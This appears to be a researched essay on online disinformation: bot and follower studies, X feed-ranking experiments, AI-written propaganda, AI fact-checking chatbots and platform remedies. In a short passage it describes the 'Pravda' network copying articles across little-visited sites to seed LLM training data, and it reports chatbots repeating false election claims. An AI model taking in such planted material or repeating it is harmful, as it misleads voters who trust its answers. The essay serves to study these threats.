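*Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021) examined two political crises instead of individual stories. The data covered about 630,000 Twitter users who discussed the 2017 referendum on Catalan independence and about 880,000 who discussed the Yellow Vests protests in France in late 2018. Software classed roughly four in ten accounts as bots. Fewer than 1% were "media" accounts, the researchers' term for accounts that behaved like bots but were verified by Twitter. These belonged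 to news organisations, journalists and public figures.

This tiny group got by far the most retweets per account. Bots retweeted others a great deal, but they did not dominate the conversation. After adjusting for factors such as follower numbers, they attracted only slightly more retweets than ordinary human accounts did.

However, four in ten is a suspiciously high share of bots. If the software mislabelled many enthusiastic protesters as bots, that alone would make bots and humans look alike in the results. Retweet counts also don't show whether bots pushed a hashtag into the trending list or raised someone else's post in the ranking, a point González-Bailón makes in Annenberg School for Communication's *Twitter Bots May Not Be as Influential as You Think*. Twitter gave the badge to accounts of public interest, but X now sells it to subscribers, so a bot operator can buy one.

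### Demand, and the people at the top

Sceptics attribute the spread of falsehoods less to bots than to people who want this material and go looking for it. Between July and December 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for about 80% of the exposure to extremist channels. In another study that Budak and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of the vaccine-sceptical content. David Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft who co-wrote the review, says in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people very rarely come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites.

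Budak and colleagues think recommendation algorithms, on average, push people towards more moderate content and show extreme content mostly to those who have already sought it. They also blame politicians and the media for exposing people to falsehoods. A president who repeats a false claim at a rally can spread it without bots, because journalists will report it.

Misinformation can still be harmful. Budak and colleagues think it does the most damage among the small groups who consume a lot of it, and they want platforms to be held accountable for what they show those groups. A few thousand people who believe that an election was stolen can do serious harm even if nobody else believes it.

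Demand is hard to separate from the effect of algorithms, though. Subscribing to an extreme channel suggests strong demand for it, but the person may have subscribed because the platform recommended the channel two years ago. To tell the two apart, researchers need to change people's feeds and see what happens, as the experiments below did.

### How far recent campaigns have reached

The studies of bots so far used data at least eight years old. Meta's August 2026 report gives follower counts for networks Meta removed this year, and the counts vary widely. Where the report counts Facebook and Instagram followers separately, some followers may appear in both counts.

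| Origin and target | Accounts, Pages and groups removed | Followers | Spending on adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: fake think tank aimed mainly at France | 24 | 200 on Facebook, 200 on Instagram | $6,400 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria: Europe and the US | 88 | 500 on Instagram | not given |
| Russia: the EU and Ukraine | 21 | 1,300 on Facebook | not given |
| Russia: Hungary's election | 10 | 15,200 on Facebook | $1,400 |
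| Iran: the US | 35 | 79,400 on Instagram | not given |
| Iran: Azerbaijan | 118 | 23,600 on Facebook, 77,200 on Instagram | not given |
| France and Spain: France and West and Central Africa | 38 | 184,200 on Facebook, 5,400 on Instagram | $21,400 |
| Israel: eight countries | 1,263 | 32,500 on Facebook, 248,000 on Instagram | $100 |

The top of the table supports the sceptics. So does Doppelganger, which Meta calls Russia's most persistent covert campaign. Its operators keep buying adverts under new accounts, and Meta says it usually blocks the adverts before anyone sees them. Meta has an interest in saying so, but the operators keep starting again from nothing, which suggests that they aren't building an audience.

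The Iranian network aimed at Americans is harder to dismiss. Its operators posed as students, activists and graphic designers in cities such as Atlanta and San Diego, ran political meme accounts, and tagged real journalists and politicians to propose working together. Its 31 Instagram accounts averaged about 2,600 followers each, so some operators have apparently learned to make content that people want to follow.

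A follower count is still a poor guide to influence. Some followers may be fake, a particular worry with the Israel-based network and its automated commenters. Real followers may never see a given post. Those who do see it may have followed the account because they already agreed with it, as with the strong Republicans of 2016, or because they liked the memes and ignored the politics. View counts have the same problem, because people can watch a video and laugh at it. To know whether a message persuaded anyone, we need to know what the same people, or very similar ones, would have thought without it.

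The most impressive recent figure for reach comes from research on Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and others. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University describe their new study of it to Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. In a process researchers call narrative laundering, the operators place an invented story online and use influencers to introduce it to communities that will want to believe it. Real people then repeat it without knowing where it came from.

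The stories accused Zelensky of buying luxuries, such as a Bugatti or a villa in Egypt, and one claimed his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had used the word "Cartier" in a post about Zelensky before, so Warren and Linvill's team could measure that story's spread by counting the posts about him that contained it. Across 11 such stories, an average of about 8% of the posts about Zelensky on X in the following week concerned the invented story.

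The 8% is a large share for a false story, but it is a share of one week's posts about Zelensky, which are a small part of what people write on X. The 0.004% for Facebook was a share of everything in Americans' feeds. The 8% also counts posts, which are easier to observe than readers, and it may include posts that mocked or corrected the story. The study covered stories that were already well documented, so it may miss less successful ones.

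Linvill argues that the campaign aims to change what people talk about rather than what they believe, and that this can matter as much as changing minds because politicians may mistake the conversation for public opinion. ScienceBlog's *AI supercharges Russian propaganda machine without losing its punch* reports that members of the US Congress were among tens of thousands of people who reshared the campaign's false story that Zelensky had bought yachts. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), Vice President JD Vance repeated another of the campaign's stories.

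Both sides can cite these cases as evidence. Sceptics say that politicians spread most falsehoods, and politicians did spread these. But covert operators had created them, so the operators are also responsible.

### Switching the ranked feed off, and on

The most direct evidence on whether bots and algorithmic amplification change opinions comes from field experiments in which researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen users. Counts of posts and followers can't show whether opinions changed. The experiments test feed algorithms, which both sides of the argument consider important, but they don't test fake accounts.

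During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users engaged less with the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. These results do not rule out an effect of ranking on politics.

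Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected another explanation. Before the Meta study began, its participants had been using a ranked feed. If that feed had influenced them and the influence lasted, switching it off would change nothing. Testing this meant switching a ranked feed on for people who hadn't been using one.

This was possible on X in 2023 because users could choose between a ranked feed and a newest-first feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. About 76% were using the ranked feed, the default, and 24% were using the newest-first one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people finished the study. The team ran it without X's help, so the company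 had no say over the design.

This amounted to two experiments. The researchers switched some people from the newest-first feed to the ranked one, and others from the ranked feed to the newest-first one. They compared each group with similar people who kept their original feed.

| | Began on newest-first and stayed | Began on newest-first, switched to ranked | Began on ranked and stayed | Began on ranked, switched to newest-first |
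|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching on the ranked feed moved people's political views to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Trump unacceptable. (The second figure differs slightly from the table because of rounding.) After seven weeks, their views were much like those of people who had been on the ranked feed all along.

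Switching it off had almost no effect. That part of the study had about 3,760 participants, compared with about 1,200 in the other, so a reversal of the same size would very probably have shown up.

The smaller group makes the main effects imprecise. The plausible range is 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities and 0.8 to 10.2 for the Trump investigations, so the true effects could be slight or nearly twice the headline figures. However, the researchers also combined all the questions about policies and current events into one index, which reduces the risk of picking out chance results, and the effect on this index was clearer.

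Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. But someone can remain an independent while growing more worried about crime or less keen on Zelensky, and opinions about current events are probably easier to shift in seven weeks than a party loyalty held for twenty years. Opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, although the sample was too small to be sure.

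### How both results can be true

Gauthier and colleagues collected the posts that several hundred participants would see in each kind of feed. The ranked feed contained somewhat more conservative posts (17.1% of the total, against 14.6%), more posts by political activists, and far fewer posts by news organisations (11.3%, against 26.7%).

The important difference is that people who were new to the ranked feed began following conservative activists it had shown them, whose posts then appeared in their newest-first feeds too. The researchers estimated that, after the seven weeks, these people's newest-first feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched, or roughly 24% of posts compared with 15%.

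Suppose Omar, who has always used a newest-first feed, tries the ranked one for a summer. It shows him an activist's angry post about crime, and he likes it and follows the activist. When he goes back to his old feed in September, he still sees the activist's posts every morning. Researchers who studied only the switch back would find no effect and might conclude that the algorithm had never had one.

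This would explain the Meta result, because that study looked only at switching the ranking off. It also fits experiments in which people left Facebook altogether. Leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the ranking, and it reduced polarisation in a 2018 experiment.

The explanation isn't proven. People who had chosen the newest-first feed may react differently to new content than other people do. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar factors, but they can't rule out differences in personality. Facebook in 2020 was also a different product from X in 2023, with a different owner, and its ranking may have had no political effect. Nobody seems to have run the reverse experiment on Facebook, switching the ranking on for people who had never had it.

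Still, on X at least, the algorithm changed whom people chose to follow, and so created some of the demand it later served. This is a problem for Budak and colleagues' claim, made before the X results came out, that algorithms mostly serve existing demand.

It is also a reason to read the 2016 study of Russian accounts more cautiously. The effects of X's ranked feed on political opinions were about 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's answer is from the average. For people's issue positions and perceptions of the candidates, Eady and colleagues could rule out only effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations, and in one of 18 cases they couldn't rule out even those. The Russian posts could therefore have had an effect as large as that of X's algorithm without the study detecting it. An effect of that size isn't likely, because the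 study's actual estimates were smaller, at around 0.05, and didn't point in Trump's favour, but the study doesn't rule it out.

### What the experiments did not measure

Neither feed experiment tested whether people believed particular falsehoods. Gauthier and colleagues asked what people thought of Zelensky, not whether they believed false claims about him, such as that he owned a Bugatti. People on the ranked feed may have liked him less because they had read false stories about him, or because they had read sincere arguments against sending money to Ukraine. A fact-checking tool could help with the false stories but would have little to correct in the sincere arguments.

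The experiments also did not isolate covert accounts. The activists whom people followed on X were, as far as anyone knows, mostly real. The results suggest why an operator might want followers more than views, since one recommendation can lead to months of posts in someone's feed. The network run from France and Spain, with its patriotic adverts, seems to have worked this way. But a large randomised test of covert propaganda would raise the same ethical problem as a test of bots.

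Many people worry most that voters will gradually lose trust and stop believing anything they read. A seven-week experiment can't detect a change that takes ten years. A longer one might also miss it, because the comparison group lives in the same country, watches the same news and talks to the same neighbours. If trust falls equally in both groups, the experiment will show no difference between them.

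Eady and colleagues add, about their own study, that a foreign campaign can succeed by provoking a reaction even if its posts persuade nobody. If Americans doubt their elections because they have heard so much about Russian interference, the operators have achieved something, and everyone who exaggerated the interference has helped them. Americans already estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation, according to a survey that Budak and colleagues cite. Exaggerating the threat can add to this distrust, which is one of the better reasons to care whether the threat is overstated.

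### Whether results from 2016 still apply

The usual reply to the sceptics is that their evidence is out of date. The Internet Research Agency employed people to write posts in a foreign language under invented American names. Linvill and Warren (2025) note in *Ukraine* that Russian operations have since changed their tactics, although they still urge the West to abandon Ukraine. Storm-1516 relies on influencers who already have audiences. A finding that the old method didn't work is therefore weak evidence about the new one.

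AI could make influence campaigns even less like those of 2016. An AI agent can argue with a single target for hours, and AI swarms, in which many such agents work together, would differ even more from the accounts used then. *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026) discusses research showing that conversations with AI can shift voters' preferences between candidates, which the posts of 2016 apparently did not.

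The evidence from real campaigns is more mixed. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a Russia-linked propaganda site before and after it began using AI to write articles. The site then covered a wider range of topics. In a survey of 880 American adults, the AI-written articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. AI had therefore saved the operators a lot of work but had not made their articles more persuasive.

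Saving work on writing should help operators a great deal if writing was what limited them, but if their difficulty was finding readers, ten times as many articles may get hardly any more readers. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that demand is the real limit, and that fears about AI and misinformation were therefore overblown.

Meta's figures offer some support for this. Every influence network in its August report used generative AI in some form, but some had only a few hundred followers while one had 248,000, so using AI doesn't guarantee an audience. Meta also says it has not yet seen operators make extensive use of AI agents that plan and adapt on their own, so these figures don't show how well such agents would do.

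*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), published in October, describes Iranian state propagandists using Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. DiResta thinks AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but even she says their effect on public opinion remains in question. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported that, before the November midterms, American officials were concerned that foreign governments would use AI tools against the elections, but that it wasn't clear they were doing so.

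AI tools that repeat false claims may matter more than better-written posts. On 20 October 2026, just after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods. A voter who had never seen the video and followed no suspicious accounts could have read the accusation in an answer from a tool they trusted. Eady and colleagues counted Russian posts in people's timelines, a method that would miss this kind of exposure.

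## The case for AI tools that help users judge claims

Some of the voters who read the false accusation against James Talarico in an AI tool's answer may have been trying to find out whether it was true. Supporters of AI help admit that the tools make such mistakes. But most readers have nobody else to ask, and supporters think an imperfect answer is usually better than none. Their argument goes roughly like this:

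1. More false and misleading claims circulate than human fact-checkers can examine.
2. By the time a correction appears, most of the people who will ever see the claim have seen it.
3. A label that only says "false" doesn't answer a particular reader's doubts.
4. AI can search, compare sources and explain what it finds, in almost any language and within seconds.
5. People who get such an explanation judge claims better than people who don't.

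If all five premises are true, users should have AI tools for checking claims. The argument fails without the fifth, because a quick and accurate explanation doesn't help a reader who ignores it.

An AI tool can be useful without being as good as a professional fact-checker. Dana, who reposted the claim about Marlow Bay's water with "is this true??", wouldn't have reached a professional at noon on a Monday, so a tool only has to do better than her own guess. It could also do worse than her guess by confidently telling her that the claim was true.

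Tests of how accurately AI judges claims provide evidence on the fourth premise, about what AI can do. Experiments on whether AI improves people's judgment test the fifth premise, and they can also test the third if they compare explanations with bare labels. Notes drafted by AI and approved by users are meant to speed up corrections, so they show how far AI can shorten the delay described in the second premise. Whether anyone can still recognise fake accounts matters mainly for tools that score accounts instead of claims.

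Someone could also accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion, because changing the platforms might work better, or whoever runs the tool might skew it to serve their own interests.

### What human checkers can't cover

In early 2025 Meta announced that, in the United States, it would stop paying independent organisations to check posts on Facebook and Instagram and rely on notes by users instead. The International Fact-Checking Network, an association of fact-checking organisations, has since published its first annual census to cover a full year after the announcement. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from the Australian university RMIT, says the census shows an industry facing "serious headwinds".

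The first premise is probably true, but counting posts exaggerates the problem. An operator with an LLM can word one false claim in a thousand ways, but one fact-checker's verdict can cover them all if software can match the posts to it. Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, says in Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* that LLMs are fairly good at summarising the story behind many separate posts. Fact-checkers can also ignore falsehoods that almost nobody sees. The shortage is probably worst for claims that matter to one town, such as those about a lead test in Marlow Bay, because national fact-checkers are unlikely to look into them.

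Fact-checkers already use AI to monitor more material. Full Fact, a British charity, has software that monitors the media for claims worth checking and has offered it to American newsrooms, according to a newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network. Kate Wilkinson, a product manager at Full Fact, says the tools "were not designed to replace fact-checkers".

Replacing journalists and fact-checkers with AI could also make the AI less accurate, because they write some of the best pages a chatbot can find when it looks up a disputed claim. A shortage of these people makes AI help attractive, but it also leaves chatbots with less of their work to find.

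Vosoughi's study of Twitter found that false stories spread much faster than true ones, which leaves little time for a correction. *Real-Time Verification Is the Only Way to Stop Viral Lies* (Levine, 2026) argues that claims have to be checked while they are spreading. It cites a warning from Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, that crowdsourced corrections often fail to curb misinformation.

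The evidence for the third premise, about bare labels, is less clear. In a trial described in *Helping Users to Assess Content Online* (2026), Ofcom, the British communications regulator, showed 6,000 adults a mock feed of ten true posts and five false ones. Some participants saw labels on the false posts saying that AI, or independent fact-checkers, had "flagged this information as fake". Others saw no labels but first took a short quiz that taught them to spot false content. The quiz helped more, even though the labels told participants which posts were false.

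That fits the idea that people need reasons as well as verdicts. However, Ofcom also tested notes that gave reasons, in the style of Community Notes, and these had no clear effect on their own. The notes also used weaker wording ("might be fake"), so the trial doesn't show whether the explanations helped.

### How many people already ask AI

People already check claims with chatbots that were not built for the purpose. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that by June 2025 "Hey @Grok, is this true?" was a common question on X, where xAI's chatbot Grok is built in. It also reported that during a four-day conflict between India and Pakistan, people who used chatbots to check rumours often got more falsehoods.

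Surveys give a rough idea of how many people use AI to judge claims. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September survey by the polling centre AP-NORC, in which 21% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterms. This figure doesn't measure how many people use AI as a fact-checker, because looking up a candidate is not quite the same as checking a claim. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that the most common uses of chatbots were searching for information and doing work.

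Many people would like help judging claims. In a poll by AP-NORC (2026) and USAFacts, an organisation that publishes government data, only 37% of American adults said it was easy to know whether information is true.

But they don't say they want it from AI. According to AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), the full report on that poll, only 9% said they would be very likely to consider information factual because an AI bot or agent had verified it, and about two-thirds said they would be unlikely to. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 76% of Americans trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever.

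People may use AI for a first look and then check elsewhere, or they may be more trusting in practice than they tell pollsters. But only 20% told AP-NORC that it is easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate. If people mean what they say, they should welcome a tool that shows them good sources more than one that only gives a verdict.

### Five kinds of tool

The proposals differ in what the tool examines and when it steps in.

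| What the tool does | When | Input | Steps | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores accounts | As the feed loads | Accounts' posts, timing and links to each other | Looks for coordination that independent people would be unlikely to produce | A warning, or an option to hide posts | AI shields (proposed) |
| Flags posts | While the user scrolls | A post's text, picture or video | Compares it with checked claims, or checks it afresh | A label or short note | The AI labels in Ofcom's trial (simulated) |
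| Answers questions | When the user has a doubt | A question or forwarded message | Searches and compares sources | An answer with links, or a statement that evidence is lacking | Grok, Dubawa, Aifa |
| Explains misleading technique | Before or during reading | The wording of a text | Looks for known tricks | The name of the trick and where it occurs | AI4Trust |
| Traces sources | Once a story is spreading | Many posts about the story | Groups them and follows them back in time | Where the story began and how it changed | West's research |

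*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) proposes that platforms offer each user an "AI shield", an optional filter for posts from swarms of AI agents that keep lasting identities and adapt to people's reactions. The shield would label posts likely to come from a swarm, briefly explain where they came from, and let the user hide them or move them down the feed.

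The scoring would happen locally, which would protect users' privacy. Their anonymous feedback would also feed a public early-warning system. Schroeder and colleagues admit that a swarm could manipulate this system by approving its own propaganda and reporting real opponents as fake.

Like other tools that score accounts, a shield wouldn't need anyone to decide what is true. But it would have to recognise accounts built to look human, which is harder than detecting the simpler bots that Botometer was detecting in 2016.

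Schroeder and colleagues also discuss AI agents that would post clearly labelled replies to a campaign. They call this "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure", because a government could use such agents against its critics. They would allow the agents only under independent oversight and only against verified manipulation.

Tools that answer questions are the most common kind so far. On X, anyone can ask Grok about a post by replying to it, and other readers can see the answer. But X's ranking favours posts that are likely to draw replies, so people who publicly ask whether a post is true may be helping it spread.

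WhatsApp encrypts messages, so platforms and fact-checkers can't easily find false ones and label them. *Fact Checking Chatbot* (Lim, 2024) describes a workaround in which users send doubtful messages to a chatbot themselves. A transcript published by PDIS, a digital-policy office in Taiwan's government, describes such a bot. A user forwards a message to the bot, which replies with a check. Much like spam reports, the forwarded messages also feed a public list of trending rumours, which groups such as the Taiwan FactCheck Center investigate. Each forwarded message therefore helps human checkers see what people are sharing in private.

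Malaysia's communications ministry launched a WhatsApp chatbot, Aifa, in January 2025 (Malay Mail, 2025). Aifa draws on official government sources and suggests other credible sources when it has no answer, according to Free Malaysia Today (2025). It accepts Malay, English, Chinese and Tamil, but is limited in Kadazan-Dusun and Iban, two languages of Malaysian Borneo.

General chatbots can be less accurate in some languages than in others, even when those languages are widely spoken. Padmanabhan (2026), in *Voters Confront Flood of AI Misinformation Ahead of Nov. 3 Midterms*, reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, asked six chatbots the same election questions in English and Spanish. About 30% of the English answers were wrong, outdated or incomplete, compared with 45% of the Spanish ones.

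Designers of these tools also have to decide which sources to allow. Rai, a chatbot from the Philippine news site Rappler, uses only Rappler's archive, which it re-indexes every 15 minutes, according to another newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news websites, launched a chatbot in June that draws on 12,000 publishers its journalists have vetted. RoundCheck describes the Global Fact-Check Chatbot, which comes from a partnership of sixty fact-checking organisations.

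A short list of sources keeps out many invented stories, but the tool's answers then reflect the gaps in that list and the loyalties of whoever made it. Aifa may be good at exposing a fake government announcement, but it is probably a poor way to find out whether a real one is truthful.

One tool from AI4Trust, a European research project, uses an LLM to look for 42 common features of disinformation, such as hints about secret conspirators or emotionally manipulative language. The tool agreed with human fact-checkers 70% of the time. Georgios Petasis, who led this part of the project, considers that good enough for picking out texts for journalists to look at. The tool needs no facts about the subject, so it could examine the Marlow Bay post immediately. But it might miss a calmly written lie or flag a frightened mother's true account of bad water.

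In *Developing Misinformation Immunity*, Musi, Carmi and colleagues (2023) present two chatbots that teach people to recognise fallacies in news for themselves. If people remember these lessons, they could use them to judge claims that no tool has checked.

Tools that trace sources are mostly for researchers so far. West and his colleagues use LLMs to follow clusters of misleading posts and see how a story starts, spreads and changes. A version for ordinary users might have shown Omar that every post about the lead test came from one page, which had published the claim at seven that morning without naming a laboratory.

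### From a post to a verdict

Suppose Dana asks a chatbot about the Marlow Bay post at noon on Monday, before reposting it. The tool first has to find a claim it can check. The post says that the water failed a lead test in March and that the mayor's office hid the result. Test records could settle the first claim. The second is harder to check because it depends on what officials knew and whether they had a duty to publish the result.

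Some claims are too vague to check as they stand. Gavi's article gives the example "Mark Carney is prime minister", which is true only of Canada. Dorsaf Sallami, a researcher at McGill University, is training a model to recognise such ambiguity and ask the user for more information instead of guessing.

The tool then searches, because the training data of an LLM that finished training months ago can't include a post from this morning. It might look for the waterworks' test results, local news and earlier fact-checks. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models checked claims poorly from built-in knowledge alone. Giving them well-chosen evidence improved their performance much more than letting them reason for longer.

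Next, it has to weigh what it finds. If thirty websites all copied the story from Marlow Bay Today, they count as one source. The waterworks is closer to the facts but has a reason to deny a failure, so the laboratory's own record would be better still.

Some operators try to mislead the AI itself. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The copies seem to be meant for the software that collects text for LLMs.

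The tool must then give a verdict or abstain. Suppose a wrong verdict does three times as much harm as a right one does good. If p is the chance that the verdict is right, the expected benefit of giving it is p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 75%. Below that, the tool should abstain. This rule works only if the tool's confidence matches how often it is right.

At noon nobody has published the March results, so the tool should tell Dana that it has found no evidence either way and link to the page where the waterworks posts its tests. If the waterworks publishes the results at five, and they show lead well below the legal limit, the tool should tell Omar that evening that the city's water passed the test, give the measured level and the limit, and link to the record.

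AI can therefore speed up checking, but it can't make evidence arrive sooner. A clever operator would choose claims that nobody can disprove for a day or two, and until then an accurate tool can only report that there isn't enough evidence to judge them. Dana might still repost the story, but perhaps with less alarm.

A tool that declines to judge a claim can also prompt journalists to investigate it. Dubawa, a WhatsApp chatbot from a Nigerian journalism centre, compares claims with reports from reputable media and tells the user when there isn't enough evidence. The centre's journalists can then investigate and publish what they find. Ismail (2026), in *Fighting fake news with AI*, describes the centre's tools as an aid to the public and local media in west Africa, especially for news about Africa. The Indian news site The Quint has a chatbot that alerts the site's journalists when it can't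 find an answer.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that commercial chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. But Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models, even about claims it had already debunked, so a chatbot may not use a good source even when one is online.

### When the claim is true and still misleads

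After the 2020 American presidential election, people who believed that Joe Biden had stolen it shared a video of poll watchers being refused entry to a polling station. The video was real, but it didn't show that officials then realised their mistake and let the watchers in.

A post might pair the video with the words "They wouldn't let our poll watchers in." The video supports the literal claim that officials refused entry. A tool that checks only that claim would call the post true, which would make the post more convincing.

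A better tool would also check the conclusions readers are likely to draw. Many would take the post to mean that officials had kept the watchers out for good, perhaps to hide fraud. This is a separate claim, which the tool can check by searching for what happened after the video ended. It might then answer: "The video is real. Officials first refused the watchers entry, then admitted them after realising their mistake. The video doesn't show fraud." This would help the reader more than a single verdict of "true" or "false".

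The tool has to guess what a post implies, which is difficult. One reader may see proof of a stolen election where another sees only confusion at the door, which is what happened. If the tool corrects a claim the poster never meant to make, the poster will reasonably feel misrepresented. It is probably safer for the tool to supply the missing fact and comment little on anyone's motives.

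## The case for changing platforms instead of equipping users

If an AI tool had given Omar a perfect answer about Marlow Bay's water on Monday evening, the firm behind the story would still have had its hundred accounts, its news page and its client, and could have started another story on Tuesday. Some researchers and regulators therefore want to change how platforms handle accounts, ranking and money, instead of asking readers to defend themselves.

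On this view, user tools also tend to help the people who need them least. Chatbots help only readers who already have doubts. Labels that appear automatically avoid this problem, but readers still have to stop and weigh each one, while the operator's software posts at almost no cost. Email providers, by comparison, filter out most fraudulent messages before delivery instead of delivering them all with a tool for checking them.

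The complaint is weaker on X, where careless users can read Grok's public answers to careful users' questions, but even there the operator loses nothing. Schroeder and colleagues add that the market is unlikely to solve the problem, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring platforms revenue, and users who can't tell which accounts are fake can't leave for a platform with fewer of them.

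### Judging behaviour instead of content

A platform that acts on false posts has to decide what is false, and at noon in Marlow Bay nobody outside the waterworks could tell whether the post was false. But the platform could already have checked whether the 80 accounts that liked it within ten minutes belonged to 80 people. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to make this kind of check because they can do it without acting as "a central arbiter of truth". They think truth can be known, and they describe professional fact-checkers as remarkably accurate and consistent. But they think a rule about authentic, independent accounts is easier to defend because it applies whatever the accounts say.

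Independent judgment makes a crowd informative. Suppose 41 neighbours each have a 60% chance of being right about whether a bridge is closed, and each makes up their own mind. The majority will be right about 90% of the time. If one of them instead controls all 41 accounts, the majority will be right 60% of the time, and less often if that person is lying. The platform can see logins, devices and timing, so it has a better chance than a reader of telling the two cases apart, and it doesn't need to know anything about the bridge.

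Some cases are hard for this approach. Real protesters also post in sudden bursts, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to distinguish them from a swarm. In "cyborg propaganda", real supporters publish AI-written posts under their own names, so the accounts are authentic but the messages aren't independent. Whether a platform should act against this practice is a political question that detection can't settle.

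### Accounts and money

Schroeder and colleagues want to make operations more expensive and more likely to be discovered, though they don't expect platforms to stop every one. Platforms would monitor continuously for coordination that is statistically unlikely among independent people, and outsiders would audit the detectors in public. Without audits, a platform could remove its owner's critics and call them a swarm, or leave a profitable swarm alone. Platforms would also have to disclose promptly when they flag an account and provide some way to correct mistakes.

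The paper also proposes stronger proof of identity, including for people who post anonymously. Suppose Dana wants to criticise her employer, a bus company. Her bank, which already knows who she is, could put a cryptographic credential on her phone. The phone would prove to the platform that she holds a valid credential without revealing her name, and the platform would allow one account per credential. Dana could post under a pseudonym, but the firm in Marlow Bay would need a hundred willing people instead of a hundred old accounts.

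People who rent out their accounts could presumably rent out their credentials too. Schroeder and colleagues also point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They propose making people verify themselves again from time to time. Real-name rules would be worse, because dissidents and whistleblowers often need anonymity to speak safely. Even an anonymous credential is dangerous if a government controls who gets one.

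A small subscription fee is a simpler deterrent, but it mostly deters low-budget operations. At $2 a month per account, the firm in Marlow Bay would pay $200 a month, and the 25,000 TikTok accounts described in the Romanian intelligence documents would have cost $50,000 a month. According to the same documents, one person gave Georgescu's promoters $381,000 in a month.

Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies that would share evidence. It would collect limited, privacy-protecting data and publish verified reports that regulators could use. Such an observatory seems useful even to someone who thinks the threat is overstated. When X announced its 200,000 suspected Chinese bots in August, an observatory could have checked how many had posted about data centres and whether anyone had read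 those posts.

The paper's other target is the trade in fake engagement, in which private sellers offer anything from extra likes to whole influence campaigns. Platforms would pay nothing for content that swarms had spread, discount fake engagement when ranking posts and sharing revenue, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. The rules would also cover political parties and their contractors. App stores and advertising markets could drop platforms that refused. In the earlier example with X's weights, ignoring the fake replies would return the false post's score to 0.06, and Omar would see the bus notice.

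Scam adverts show why outsiders doubt that platforms will do this voluntarily. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, concerns millions of deceptive adverts that appeared billions of times in the EU. In the Commission's preliminary view, Meta failed to adapt its systems to detect the fake accounts that posted them in bulk. The Commission suggests verifying advertisers as one remedy. Verification might have hindered the network run from France and Spain, which built its audience with adverts, but would hardly have hindered the Israel-based network, which relied on fake comments.

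### Marks that show where a picture came from

Provenance standards apply a similar idea to pictures and videos. The best-known one, whose marks are called Content Credentials, comes from C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program that supports the standard attaches a record of how it made or changed the file. It also computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. A reader's software can check the signature and recompute the fingerprint. If someone has altered the file without recording the change, the fingerprints won't match.

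A valid mark shows who or what signed the file and that nobody has altered the signed content since. It doesn't show that the caption is true. The genuine video of poll watchers being refused entry would have passed the check, and so would a signed, unaltered photograph of a forged document.

At present, a missing provenance mark shows very little about how an image was made. Many cameras don't add marks, platforms often strip them on upload, and screenshots don't preserve them. Some AI image generators mark their output as AI-made, but an operator can use a different generator or remove the mark.

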